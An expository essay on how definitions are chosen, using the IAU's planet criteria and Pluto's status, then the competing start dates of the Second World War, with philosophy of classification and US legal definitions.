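Whether Pluto has cleared its neighbourhood looks like a question for measurement, but only once somebody has said what to measure. Soter (2006), in *What is a Planet?*, submitted a proposal on the day the committee's draft came out. He divides a body's mass, *M*, by the total mass, *m*, of everything else that shares its orbital zone:

μ = *M* / *m*

Two bodies share a zone if their orbits reach a common distance from the Sun, their periods differ by less than a factor of ten, and no resonance prevents close encounters between them. For Earth, *m* is the mass of the near-Earth asteroids, and for Pluto it is roughly the mass of the Kuiper Belt. The table gives masses as multiples of Earth's.

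| Body | Its own mass | Other mass in its zone | Soter's ratio μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 0.0000006 | 1,700,000 |
| Neptune | 17.1 | 0.0007 | 24,000 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 0.000021 | 5,100 |
| Ceres | 0.00015 | 0.00045 | 0.33 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Mars has the lowest ratio of the eight planets, about 15,000 times that of Ceres. Earth has more than a million times the mass of its neighbours, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of its own. Excluding Pluto's mass from the Kuiper Belt's raises Pluto's ratio to 0.08. Soter put the boundary at 100 and called the number "somewhat arbitrary but not critical". Any number from 1 to 5,000 would select the same eight bodies.

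The verdict on Neptune does not depend on the rule about resonances, although the rule may seem designed to help Neptune by excluding Pluto from its zone. Neptune has about 560 times the mass of the entire Kuiper Belt. Soter does count the few Kuiper Belt bodies that could collide with Neptune, which lowers its ratio by about 29% on his figures, not the 40% he states.

Mercury's ratio is more sensitive to which bodies are counted. Soter counts only near-Earth asteroids against it, which gives a ratio of 91,000. Counting the whole asteroid belt would lower the ratio to about 92, just under his boundary of 100. That would be odd, because most of those asteroids never come near Mercury, but it shows that the size of the gap depends on how one defines a zone. Even at 92, Mercury's ratio would be almost 300 times that of Ceres.

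Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, asks whether a body is able to clear its orbit, and not whether it has done so. When a small object passes a planet, the planet's gravity changes the object's orbital energy a little. The changes are as likely to be gains as losses, so they add up slowly, like the steps of someone who picks a direction at random each time. Heavier planets give bigger kicks. Planets farther from the Sun take longer over each orbit, and so give fewer kicks in a given time. From this Margot calculates the smallest mass that could empty a planet's zone within 10 billion years, which is about how long the Sun will burn hydrogen in its core. For a body orbiting the Sun, the required mass is about

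*M*(clear) = 0.00124 × *a*^(9/8)

where the mass is in Earth masses and *a* is the average distance from the Sun in astronomical units, so that *a* = 1 for Earth. A body's score, Π, is its actual mass divided by this required mass, and it qualifies as a planet if Π is at least 1.

At about 39.5 astronomical units from the Sun, Pluto would need a mass of about 0.078 Earths to clear its orbit. Its mass is 0.0022 Earths, about 35 times too small, which gives Π = 0.028. Earth scores 810, Neptune 300 and Mars 54, while Ceres scores 0.04 and Eris 0.02. The gap is smaller than Soter's, but Mars still scores over a thousand times higher than Ceres. Margot also tried changing the assumptions. Allowing a tenth of the time makes the required mass about six times larger, but doesn't change which bodies in the Solar System meet the criterion.

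Margot's score is easier to apply than Soter's ratio because it needs only masses and orbits. Soter's ratio requires a census of small bodies, and *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) notes that astronomers still can't detect small objects near planets of other stars. In 2015, Margot could classify about 99% of the known exoplanets and candidates, and all of those passed.

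Alan Stern, who led the New Horizons mission, has a well-known objection to any rule of this kind. The website Skyfall Meteorites quotes him as saying that Earth could not clear a zone as far out as Pluto's either, so the IAU definition would exclude Earth, Mercury, Venus or Mars at that distance. By Margot's formula, only Mercury would be excluded. At Pluto's distance, Earth would score about 13, Venus about 10 and Mars about 1.4.

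Other calculations give Stern more support. An Earth compared with the present Kuiper Belt would have a Soter ratio of about 33, which is below Soter's cut-off of 100 but above the cut-off of 10 that he also thought acceptable. Basri and Brown's *Planetesimals to Brown Dwarfs* gives a rough estimate that a body there would need about one Earth mass to clear its surroundings, which would make Earth a borderline case. The word "cleared" therefore doesn't settle the imaginary Earth's status, but it does settle Pluto's, because Pluto falls far short on all three calculations.

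Stern's underlying point still holds, because distance matters under Margot's criterion. Margot accepts that an Earth 400 times farther from the Sun than ours would not be a planet. He compares this to geologists calling the same molten rock magma below ground and lava above it.

### The gap and what to do with it

Soter writes that nature provides "a suitable criterion for planetary status". This is partly right, because masses and orbits determine the gap. But the existence of the gap doesn't establish that we should use it to define "planet".

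The clearest evidence for this comes from Stern himself. In 2002 he and Harold Levison calculated how effectively each body scatters its neighbours, and found a roughly 100,000-fold gap between the smallest of the eight planets and the largest asteroids and Kuiper Belt objects. They proposed that any non-stellar body whose gravity dominates its shape should count as a planet, and used the gap only to separate "überplanets" above it from "unterplanets" below it. Soter discussed the same result four years later and agreed about where the gap is, but he used it as the boundary between planets and other bodies.

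Margot and colleagues tried to make the choice less personal by using a clustering algorithm. They ran it on the Π scores of the 18 most massive bodies that orbit the Sun directly, and it grouped the scores so that each was close to its group's average. The algorithm found two clusters, one with the eight planets and one with the other ten bodies. Several other algorithms gave the same result.

The researchers had not told the algorithm which bodies were planets, but they had chosen which numbers to give it. When they gave it masses instead, two groupings fit almost equally well. One separated the eight planets from the rest, and the other had three groups: the four giant planets, the four rocky planets, and the rest. Both fit because the gap in mass below Mercury is not much wider than the gap between the rocky planets and the giants. Mercury is about 20 times as massive as Eris, and Uranus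 is about 15 times as massive as Earth. An astronomer who went by mass alone could therefore defend counting only the four giants as planets, which would exclude Earth.

The researchers prefer Π because a body that dominates its zone gathers or scatters most of the material there, which affects everything that happens to it afterwards. This is partly why Earth grew large enough to hold an atmosphere and oceans. That is a good argument that the gap matters for understanding how planets form. The researchers admit that drawing rules from a single planetary system is risky, since ours may be unusually orderly. Exoplanet data support their case so far, since the lowest score among 5,443 objects is about 85. But telescopes find heavy planets more easily than light ones, so future surveys could find bodies inside the gap.

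Their paper proposes two definitions. The first keeps the IAU's approach but replaces "cleared" with Margot's formula, extends it to other stars, and adds an upper limit of 13 Jupiter masses, above which a body can fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Under the second, simpler definition, a planet orbits one or more stars, brown dwarfs (bodies too light to burn ordinary hydrogen as stars do) or stellar remnants, and has a mass between 10²³ kg and 13 Jupiter masses. Mercury has about three times the minimum mass, and Pluto has about an eighth of it. The second definition would count a body like Earth as a planet at any distance from its star, which meets Stern's objection while still excluding Pluto. UBC Science's *What exactly is a planet?* describes the project as "drawing a line in the sand".

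### Planets by their geology

In 2017 Kirby Runyon, Stern and others proposed what they call the geophysical definition, under which a planet is any body too light ever to have undergone nuclear fusion but heavy enough for its own gravity to make it round, whatever it orbits. According to Skyfall Meteorites, the Solar System has about 110 known planets by this definition. They include Pluto, Eris, Ceres, our Moon and the other large moons.

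Stern and colleagues use this definition throughout their review of the New Horizons results. They call Pluto and Charon planets, and describe the pair as a binary planet, because small round worlds have much the same features and processes as large ones. New Horizons photographed a basin of frozen nitrogen about 1,000 km wide whose surface is divided into cells, probably because warmer ice rises in the middle of each cell and cooler ice sinks at the edges. The basin has no craters, which suggests that its surface is less than 100 million years old. Pluto also has mountains about 5 km high and what look like glaciers flowing down from the uplands. A geologist can compare Pluto with Mars in many ways, and whether either has cleared its orbit hardly matters to the comparison.

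Soter's main objection to roundness is that no gap separates round bodies from the rest. The rocky asteroid Vesta is 538 km across and clearly not round, while Saturn's icy moon Mimas is only about 395 km across and looks round. Shape depends on strength and density as well as size, and someone must still decide whether a body that is 1% or 10% out of shape counts as round. Margot and colleagues examined 62 bodies and found that the doubtful cases span about a hundredfold range in mass. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) also criticizes the IAU's text for setting no quantitative standard for roundness. The IAU faces this problem when it uses roundness to separate dwarf planets from smaller bodies, but not when it identifies planets, because every known body that dominates its orbit is also heavy enough to be round.

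A category is harder to apply at its edge when no gap separates the things inside it from the things outside, but it can still be useful. Climbers find the word "mountain" useful even though there is no gap between hills and mountains. Pluto, with a diameter of nearly 2,400 km, is far from the edge.

The disagreement about moons is more fundamental. Stern holds that astronomers classify objects by their properties, not by what they are near. Soter replies that the word "moon" already depends on what a body orbits, and that two moons are larger than Mercury. Margot and colleagues add that Io's volcanoes exist only because Io orbits Jupiter, so a classification that ignores the orbit leaves out the most important thing about Io. But this shows only that the orbit is important, and astronomers who use the geophysical definition can still record it. They can call Io a planet that orbits Jupiter,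 much as biologists can call a whale a mammal that lives in the sea.

### What happened to the asteroids

People on the IAU's side often appeal to the precedent of Ceres, which Giuseppe Piazzi discovered in 1801 and astronomers welcomed as a planet. Then they found other bodies in similar orbits and reclassified them all as asteroids. Basri and Brown say that Ceres lost its status after a few years, mostly because of "the company it kept". Soter dates the change to about 1851, when astronomers knew of 15 asteroids and began numbering them in order of discovery. If so, removing Pluto after the Kuiper Belt discoveries only repeated what astronomers had done with Ceres.

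In *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets*, Metzger, Sykes and colleagues (2018) found that asteroids were still being called planets in the mid-twentieth century. A book of 1816 lists eleven primary planets, including Ceres, Pallas, Juno and Vesta, and an article of 1867 reports the hundredth known planet. As late as 1951, *Science News-Letter* reported that thousands of known planets circle the Sun, and named nine of them as the chief ones. Astronomers complained about the work of tracking so many, but the researchers found no one who proposed renaming them to solve the problem. The only person they found using shared orbits as an argument against calling asteroids planets before the recent dispute was William Herschel, in 1802, and he soon stopped relying on it.

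For each year, they also compared the number of scholarly papers containing "minor planet" or "small planet" with the number containing "asteroid". The ratio averaged about 44% from 1801 to 1957, then dropped to about 11% by 1961 and stayed there for three and a half decades. The German equivalents fell from about 80% of papers on small bodies to about 20% by the late 1960s. These declines came long after astronomers had found large numbers of asteroids, but they coincide with new evidence that many asteroids are irregular fragments of larger bodies, which Gerard Kuiper had argued in the early 1950s. Kuiper still described Ceres as a true planet in 1950, although it shares its region with thousands of other asteroids.

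The quotations are better evidence than the word counts. People can keep using "minor planet" as a fixed phrase after they stop thinking of asteroids as planets, and the researchers say that a later rise in its use came mostly from references to two publications with the phrase in their titles. Two of the researchers, Stern and Runyon, also support the geophysical definition. But the quotations are hard to explain if astronomers had stopped regarding asteroids as planets by 1851.

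It is less clear that the change supports a definition based on present-day geology. Kuiper's argument was about how asteroids formed, which is different from their current shape or composition. Even if everyone agreed on what the reasons were in the 1950s, astronomers now would not have to use them. The history rules out the claim that Pluto's reclassification followed an established rule, but it doesn't settle whether the new rule is a good one.

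Metzger and colleagues conclude that astronomers should let a definition emerge from scientific usage instead of voting on one. That would change how astronomers decide, but they would still be making a decision rather than a measurement. In the 1950s, many authors separately stopped writing "minor planet", each considering what colleagues would understand, and this created a new convention without a meeting.

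### Whether a definition can be better or worse

Slater calls the choice between "discovery" and "arbitrary convention" a false dilemma, and argues against both halves.

There is a plausible case that astronomers discovered, rather than decided, that Pluto is not a planet. People once grouped whales with fish, and biologists discovered that this was wrong. Perhaps "planet" always meant "the same kind of thing as Mars and Jupiter, whatever that turns out to be". If so, astronomers learned from the gap that Pluto had never been a planet, even when textbooks listed it as one.

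Slater answers with an example from the philosopher Joseph LaPorte. Biologists who classify by ancestry want a group to include all the descendants of a common ancestor. The traditional reptiles don't, because crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Biologists could fix this by adding the birds or removing the crocodiles. If both options were open, removing the crocodiles would not amount to discovering that they aren't reptiles. "Planet" was in the same position in 2006. Mars and Jupiter are round and dominate their orbits, while Pluto is round but doesn't dominate its orbit. Studying Mars and Jupiter more closely won't reveal which of these two features had determined what "planet" meant.

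Slater rejects the other half of the dilemma, arguing that norms guide these choices and that people can give reasons for the norms. One of his examples is the platypus, which has fur and produces milk but lays eggs. Naturalists could have insisted that mammals give birth to live young, but they broadened the category to include the platypus. Slater suggests that they were following a norm against "lonely categories", since a class containing almost nothing but the platypus would convey little information. The same norm would explain why Pluto stayed a planet while it was the only known object of its kind, and why astronomers questioned its status once they found others.

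This fits a remark on UCLA's teaching page *What makes a planet?* that few people would think of calling Pluto a planet if they discovered it today among its "friends". Slater thinks astronomers might well have called it one if they had found it in about 1980, with good instruments but before the other discoveries. If both are right, Pluto's classification has depended partly on the order in which people found these objects.

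The evidence for this norm is thin. It rests mainly on two cases, and biologists are content to give the bat-eared fox a genus to itself. Slater replies that a stronger norm, classifying by ancestry, overrides it in that case. He may be right, but a norm is hard to test if it is said to be overridden whenever it doesn't fit. His general claim doesn't depend on this norm, though. Basri and Brown list several reasons astronomers have for choosing one definition over another. Astronomers want a definition that is short, precise and easy to apply to what they can observe, and that has "cultural support", meaning that it doesn't offend strong and widespread ideas of what a planet is.

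Slater also uses a norm to criticise the IAU. He argues that good categories rest on stable features, and that having a clear orbit is not very stable. If a wandering planet crowded Earth's orbit, Earth would stop being a planet even though Earth itself had not changed. Margot's version largely meets this objection, because Earth would still have the *ability* to clear its orbit. Margot's definition is therefore better in this respect, even though both definitions give the same eight planets today.

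Some failings are failings for everyone. The 2006 text requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so on its own it makes none of the thousands of known exoplanets a planet. Supporters of Pluto and opponents of Pluto can agree that this is a defect. They disagree where their purposes differ, as a comparison of the main proposals shows:

| Definition | Planets in the Solar System | What one learns from the label |
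|---|---|---|
| IAU, adopted 2006 | 8 | The body is round and dominates its orbit |
| IAU draft of 16 August 2006 | 12 | The body is round and is not a moon |
| Margot and colleagues' simpler proposal | 8 | The body's mass lies between two limits, and it orbits a star or something similar |
| Geophysical definition | About 110 | Gravity has made the body round, whatever it orbits |
| Nine historical planets and anything bigger than the smallest | 9 or 10 | The body is on the familiar list, or would not look out of place there by size |

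Someone modelling how a disc of dust turns into a few large worlds will want the first or third definition, while someone studying ice volcanoes will prefer the fourth. The fifth is of little use to either, but it would have been easier for teachers.

Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a grouping that supports explanation and prediction, such as gold or electrons. We can predict a ring's melting point from the fact that it is gold, but not from the fact that it was a birthday present. P. D. Magnus argues in *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* (2012) that a category is a natural kind relative to a field of enquiry, if scientists in that field need it to explain and predict successfully. He thinks that the eight planets form such a kind. But if kinds are relative to fields, round worlds could also be a natural kind in geology, so Magnus's account gives the IAU's eight a real basis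 without showing that the geologists are wrong.

John Dupré has long defended this sort of pluralism. He holds that there are many real similarities among things, and that people with different interests can classify things by different similarities without any of these people being wrong. Slater describes a parallel case from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Many biologists define a species as a group of animals that can breed with one another, but palaeontologists can't observe extinct animals breeding, so those who study changes of form divide lineages by form.

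Critics worry that pluralism allows anything. The biologist Michael Ghiselin complained that it gives no objective way to decide which similarities count. For example, someone could define a planet as a body that its discoverer first saw on a Tuesday. The members would share a real similarity, and astronomers could apply the definition without error. But it would predict nothing else about them, so it would fail by the standards of everyone who studies planets. Slater thinks this is all the objectivity one can have. We can defend a norm by the aims it serves, and those aims by further aims, but the world imposes no final aim, so a person who only wanted to know about Tuesdays would not be contradicting any fact about the Solar System.

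This need not cause much trouble, as the word "continent" shows. Australia, the smallest continent, has about three and a half times the area of Greenland, the largest island, so the gap between them is a convenient place to draw a line. But many people count Europe and Asia as two continents, although no ocean separates them, and geologists who study the Earth's crust divide it up in other ways. Few people think that these geologists have proved school atlases wrong, or that Europe's debatable status as a continent makes its coastline a matter of opinion.

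The arguments about Pluto are more heated partly because both sides want the word "planet" and the attention that new planets get. Basri and Brown admit this when they write that scientists care about the definition "in part because society cares". To that extent the dispute is a negotiation over what the word should mean. Planetary scientists still communicate easily enough when they need to. Stern and colleagues say in their introduction that they prefer the geophysical definition to the IAU's. An astronomer who rejects that definition can read the rest of their review without misunderstanding any result, because the definition is in effect part of each statement.

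The IAU still uses its 2006 definition in 2026. Margot and Gladman submitted a replacement in December 2023 and again early in 2024, but by March 2024 it appeared that the IAU would not put it before that year's General Assembly. The assembly meets every three years, so they expected no meaningful action before 2027. Members can now vote electronically, and many more than 400 could take part. Pluto would still not be a planet if members adopted either of the proposals by Margot and colleagues, but it would be one of about 110 planets if they adopted the geophysical definition.

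## When the Second World War began

Most people taught history at a Western school would say the Second World War began in 1939. Many historians now give an earlier date and a few give a later one, although they agree about what happened in Poland in September 1939. No institution has the authority over the war's name that the IAU has over the official use of "planet", so each author has to choose a date. To understand this choice, we need to distinguish the fighting from the declarations of war, and both from the practice of counting many conflicts as one war.

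The main dates in the fighting are not in doubt. After the Mukden Incident of 18 September 1931, Japanese forces occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Chinese and Japanese troops clashed at the Marco Polo Bridge, near Beijing, on 7 July 1937, and a full-scale Japanese invasion followed. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Although soldiers were Polish or Japanese only because of institutions, the shells killed people regardless of what anyone had agreed to.

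Declarations of war are institutional facts, and their dates don't always match those of the fighting. Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, but the armies in Western Europe mostly sat still for months. According to an article on HistoryNet, British bombers dropped leaflets over the Ruhr. China did not declare war on Japan until 9 December 1941, more than four years after Japan's full-scale invasion, partly because American neutrality law restricted arms sales to countries at war.

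The starting date of the Second World War depends on how people group battles. The fighting and the declarations of war don't determine whether a battle in Shanghai and a battle in Poland belong to the same war.

### Eight dates for one war

In 2006 the historian Brett Holman called the years from 1919 to 1939 "interwar", and a reader, Jonathan Dresner, objected that major fighting in China had begun in 1937. Holman replied on the blog Airminded with *Pick a date, any date*, in which he applied three criteria and got a different date from each. Three months later, a letter in Perspectives on History (2007), an American magazine for historians, called for a debate on whether 1939 was an appropriate starting date at all. Richard Overy goes back further, to 1931, in *Blood and Ruins*, his history of the war up to 1945. In *The Many Wars Within the Last Great War*, a piece from that book, he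 calls the conventional chronology "no longer useful".

| Proposed start | Criterion that yields it | Who uses or suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Both world wars are phases of one long crisis | Some historians, who speak of a second Thirty Years War |
| 18 September 1931 | The first conquest by a future Axis power | Overy; China's education ministry, for the war with Japan |
| 7 July 1937 | The first sustained fighting between countries on opposite sides of the later war | The letter in Perspectives on History; Holman, as the "objective" answer |
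| 1 September 1939 | The invasion that brought Britain and France into the war | Conventional Western accounts |
| 3 September 1939 | The day on which people in Britain thought that their war had started | Holman, in practice, as a historian of Britain |
| 10 June 1940 | Heavy ground fighting becomes possible on two continents | Holman, as the geographical answer |
| 22 June 1941 | Germany attacks the Soviet Union, which is partly in Asia | One of Holman's readers |
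| December 1941 | The European and Asian wars join | The same reader, who thinks the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued for it |

The letter in Perspectives on History calls the 1939 date a "striking example of Eurocentricism". Two of the main participants had already been fighting for over two years when Germany invaded Poland, and leaving those years out makes the war in Asia look as if it followed from the war in Europe. The letter objects to how the date treats whose fighting counts as part of the war, and doesn't accuse anyone of getting a fact wrong.

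The reader who proposed the 1941 dates objects that the war of 1937 was only regional, but notices that the same objection applies to September 1939, when Germany was fighting Poland, Britain and France. If a regional war can be the start of a world war, China's came first; otherwise, the world war began later than 1939. So anyone who defends 1939 needs to find a difference between the two regional wars, and the best candidate is probably the British and French empires. Australia and New Zealand were at war from 3 September, and by December British and German warships were fighting in the South Atlantic. That is a real difference, but so is the intensity of the fighting, which was far greater in China in 1937 than anywhere in western Europe before May 1940.

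Holman argues that the war started in 1937 because that is when China and Japan, which were on opposite sides, became the first participants to start fighting. Holman calls this answer objective but assumes that the fighting in China was part of "the war", which is the point in dispute. The argument may also prove too much, because the same reasoning would put the start of the war in 1935. Italy invaded Ethiopia that year, Ethiopian guerrillas kept fighting, and British-led forces helped them drive the Italians out in 1941.

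Holman defends the date of 3 September 1939 by appealing to what people thought at the time. Few Britons in 1937 saw the war in China as the start of their own next war, but their reactions on 3 September show that they thought something had changed. Even the start of Britain's war is disputed, though. Another reader quotes Oliver Stanley, a minister who, while arguing about defence spending in February 1939, told the Cabinet that "from one point of view we were already at war". Yet another cites Thomas Hobbes, who held that war includes the whole time during which the will to fight is known. Holman reasonably asks whether Britain could have won or lost Stanley's war if no fighting had followed, but also allows that Britain may have slid into war gradually from about 1934, with a "steeper grade" on 3 September.

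The geographical test starts from the word "world". Holman proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a war is a world war only if intensive ground combat is possible on at least two continents. Such combat became possible in Africa when Italy declared war on Britain and France. HistoryNet similarly points out that the "world" was hardly at war in September 1939 and that the conflict took a couple of years to become "World War II".

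This is true, but it doesn't show that 1939 is the wrong date. Queen Elizabeth II was born in 1926 and became queen in 1952. Similarly, a war could begin in one year and become a world war in another. The number of continents gives a reason to move the starting date only if a world war can't start out as something smaller. In the discussion below the post, Holman ends up separating the question of when Britain's war started from the question of when the war became a world war.

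Overy argues for 1931 on the basis of what the various conflicts had in common. In Overy's account, Britain and France dominated a global order of empires, and Japan, Italy and Germany tried to secure their future by conquering empires of their own. The seizure of Manchuria was an early step in these conquests, so it belongs to the same war as the invasion of Poland. Klug (2023), in *Book Review*, summarises the story as an Asian war that began in 1931 and merged with the European war when Japan attacked America. Overy also includes civil wars in China, Ukraine, Italy and Greece, and "civilian wars" against occupiers. According to The Irish Times, historians now prefer the concept of a "long" Second World War of this kind.

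Overy's grouping explains things that a start in 1939 leaves out, such as why three governments so far apart turned to conquest within a decade. But Overy also thinks little is gained by separating the two world wars, and says the fighting ended only in the decade after 1945. If the crisis of empires makes all this one war, that war could run from 1914 to the 1950s. The dates on the book's cover, 1931 to 1945, seem to be a compromise between Overy's argument and what readers expect from a book about the Second World War.

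### China's war becomes six years longer

On 3 January 2017, China's Ministry of Education told its regional offices to replace every mention of the "eight-year war of resistance" against Japan with "14-year", according to Quartz's *China is rewriting textbooks so its eight-year war of resistance against Japan*. This moved the war's starting date from 1937, at the Marco Polo Bridge, to 1931, with the Mukden Incident. China Daily's *Textbooks revised to underscore 14-year anti-Japanese war* (2017) reports that the order covered textbooks in all disciplines.

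The number of years also depends on how one counts. On History News Network's *Pick a date, any date* (2006), a copy of Holman's post with other comments, Dresner mentions the name "Fifteen Years War" for a conflict that starts with the same events in Manchuria. The period from September 1931 to August 1945 is just under fourteen years long but includes parts of fifteen calendar years.

The ministry gave several reasons. Caixin Global's *China's History Textbooks Told to Modify Date War Began Against Japan* (2017) reports that it wanted to "fully reflect the crimes" Japan committed during the invasion. Dawn's *China makes war with Japan six years longer* adds that it wanted to "strengthen patriotic education" and regarded the occupation of Manchuria and the wider war as "parts of the same whole". Sun's *Texts to recognize entire war of resistance* (2017) says scholars and the public supported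 the change, while Lo's *Textbooks change* describes it as the ministry's latest move to boost nationalism.

We can check the claim about "parts of the same whole" against events. Japan held Manchuria throughout and kept extending its control into northern China, which supports the claim. But the two sides signed a truce in May 1933, and the letter in Perspectives on History mentions specialists who question the continuity between 1931 and 1937. Caixin Global notes that many Chinese historians had also argued that the war lasted eight years. The appeal to patriotic education is different because it concerns the date's effect on pupils. It would support the fourteen-year count equally well even if there had been no fighting between 1931 and 1937.

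A poor reason for choosing the new date doesn't make it wrong, though learning of that reason may lead a reader to distrust it. Matson, in *From Regional to National*, quotes Mao Zedong saying in 1937 that the war had started in 1931, and Overy starts in the same year for reasons unrelated to Chinese schools. Yang (2025), in *Book unveils China's untold chapters of WWII*, an article in the state-run China Daily, praises Overy's book for challenging the Eurocentric timeline.

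The ministry changed the start date of the War of Resistance, but that war need not have begun when the Second World War did. In a 2015 remark that Matson also quotes, Xi Jinping called the Mukden Incident the starting point of the War of Resistance but only the "prologue" of the global war. A Chinese pupil who writes "1931" and a Polish pupil who writes "1939" may therefore be answering different questions. One of Holman's readers knew a Taiwanese officer who did not think the War of Resistance was part of the Second World War.

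### Sentences that nobody could have known at the time

The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out in the 1960s that historians often describe an event by referring to something that happened later. He called these descriptions narrative sentences. Van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* that such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes what happened in 1618, when Protestant nobles in Prague threw Catholic officials out of a window, but "Thirty Years" also refers to the end of the war in 1648.

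Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who writes down everything as it happens, including what people are thinking. The chronicler would record the scene at the window perfectly but could not add that the Thirty Years War had begun, because in 1618 nobody knew how long the fighting would last.

"The Second World War began on 1 September 1939" works in the same way. A perfect record of that day would include every tank that crossed the Polish frontier, but not the fact that a world war had started. If Germany and its enemies had made peace in October, the same tanks would have started a short war over Poland. Some people already spoke of a second world war that September, but they were making a forecast. Van den Akker similarly contrasts calling a book an "instant classic" when it comes out with calling it a classic twenty years later, since the two claims rest on different evidence.

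Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" was already true in 1618. Roth (2016), in *Back to the Future*, reads Danto as holding that the sentence is true of 1618, though even a perfect observer could not have known it then. *What did Danto show?* reads Danto's view of time as implying that the sentence was neither true nor false in 1618, because the future it refers to was still open.

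*What did Danto show?* also denies that history is special in this respect. When a population of animals splits in two, biologists can't tell whether a new species is forming until many generations later. In other cases, observers lack a concept rather than knowledge of the future. Charles Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils in 1831 and failed to notice the scratched rocks and moraines left by a glacier. People in 1939, by contrast, had the concept of a world war because they had lived through one, but they didn't know whether another was starting.

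Danto concluded that there is "an element of sheer arbitrariness" in history, since describing an event completely would mean placing it in all the right stories, including those that have not finished. But a sentence's truth can depend on later events without depending on any norm. "The fatal infection began on Tuesday" is a narrative sentence, and no doctor could have known on Tuesday that it was true. Its truth depends only on when the infection began and whether it killed the patient.

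Unlike "the fatal infection", a name like "the Second World War" covers many events that somebody has grouped together. Historians likewise use "the Thirty Years War" for a series of conflicts that drew in Bohemia, Denmark, Sweden and France. Once we know which conflicts belong to the series, its length is a matter of record, so if anything is arbitrary, it is the decision to group them.

### What makes one grouping better than another

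Philosophers of history call this colligation, a term W. H. Walsh introduced to the field. A historian colligates by treating separate events as parts of one whole, such as when paintings, translations and buildings in fifteenth-century Italy are treated as parts of the Renaissance. C. Behan McCullagh stressed that some colligatory concepts are also used to classify. Historians use "revolution", for example, both to unite the events in France after 1789 and to put them in the same class as the events in Russia in 1917. "World war" also has both uses. Historians classify when they decide how many continents must see fighting for a war to count as a world war, and they colligate when they decide whether the conflict in Manchuria was part of the Second World War.

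In *On the role of colligation in historical explanatory competition*, Namura (2020) argues that historians justify a colligation differently from a plain statement about an event. A newly discovered diary might make it more likely that a certain bomb fell on Shanghai on a certain day, but not that the battle for Shanghai was part of the Second World War.

According to Roth, the philosopher Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen goes further and denies that colligatory concepts are true or false of the past at all. No evidence makes one of them uniquely correct, in Kuukkanen's view, but historians can still compare rivals by five criteria: exemplification, coherence, comprehensiveness, scope and originality. We can try these on the dates of the war:

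- Exemplification, or how well the events show what the name suggests, favours a late start, since the fighting in December 1941 was worldwide and the fighting in 1931 was not.
- Coherence favours a grouping whose parts are closely connected. The campaigns in Europe from 1939 to 1945 do well here, and everything from 1914 to the 1950s does badly.
- Comprehensiveness and scope favour Overy, whose war takes in Manchuria, Poland and the collapse of the colonial empires.
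- Originality also favoured an early start once, but it does so less now that many historians have adopted one.

Originality is a strange criterion for choosing a date, because the case for 1931 does not get weaker as more people accept it. Originality makes more sense as a test of whether a book was worth writing. The other criteria conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

Kuukkanen may also concede too much in saying that groupings are not true or false, since the reasons for a grouping often are true or false. One reason to count the war in China as part of the Second World War is that it led the United States to cut off Japan's oil, and Japan attacked American and British territory in 1941 largely as a result. If documents showed that Japan would have attacked anyway, the case for a 1937 start would be weaker. The letter in Perspectives on History similarly rejects 1936, the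 start of the Spanish Civil War, because Spain stayed out of the fighting from 1939 to 1945. No one counts the bloody war between Bolivia and Paraguay from 1932 to 1935 as part of the Second World War, because it neither led to the later fighting nor merged with it.

Evidence can rule out some groupings and weaken others, but several remain, and historians then have to rely on their shared standards. Van den Akker thinks that these standards hold the subjective element "firmly" in check, for instance by requiring a history to be consistent with other histories. Roth is less confident. Kuukkanen wants standards of reason that hold for every community, but also describes justification as a social practice. Roth replies that in a social practice, what counts as a good reason depends on what the other participants leave unchallenged, and is open to the idea that historians can't do better. If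 Roth is right, "The Second World War began in 1939" expresses a shared-norm belief, although a great deal of evidence constrains the norm.

### Dates that a law fixes

Lawmakers can't leave the matter open, because officials have to know who qualifies for a benefit. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the laws on veterans' benefits, "World War II" means the period from 7 December 1941 to 31 December 1946. A soldier who enlisted in January 1946, months after Japan surrendered, therefore counts as having served during the war. The definition doesn't apply to two chapters. One of them, on housing loans, has its own dates in *38 USC 3701*. The Social Security Administration's *Definitions*, for a benefit paid to some veterans, give different dates again.

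| Purpose in United States law | The war begins | The war ends |
|---|---|---|
| Most veterans' benefits | 7 December 1941 | 31 December 1946 |
| Veterans' housing loans | 16 September 1940 | 25 July 1947 |
| A Social Security benefit for some veterans | 16 September 1940 | 24 July 1947 |

The earlier starting date is the day President Roosevelt signed a peacetime draft into law. Someone who served from October 1940 to November 1941 served during "World War II" under the Social Security definition but not under the general definition for veterans. These laws don't contradict each other, or the historians, because each defines the name for its own purposes. The historians' question of which events belong together hardly arises for these laws. A law can instead be criticized for treating some group of veterans unfairly.

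In the U.S. Code, the dates of a war can depend on where a veteran served. The First World War ends on 11 November 1918 for most veterans but on 1 April 1920 for those who served in Russia. The "Vietnam era" begins on 1 November 1955 for veterans who served in Vietnam and on 5 August 1964 for everyone else. Varying the dates is a sensible way to decide who gets a pension, but it would be odd for a historian to say that a war began in different years for different soldiers.

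### Whether the United States was at war on 7 December 1941

Life-insurance policies at the time often used the word "war" without defining it. A fragment of a Japanese bomb or shell killed Captain Mervyn Bennion, who commanded the battleship *West Virginia*, soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. His policy with New York Life paid double for accidental death, but not if the death resulted from "war or any act incident thereto". Broadus West, a seaman, died in the same attack. His policies with Palmetto State Life also paid extra for accidental death, but not if he died while "engaged in military or naval service in time of war". Congress's declaration of war took effect at 4:10 p.m. Washington time the next day, about 27 hours after the attack began.

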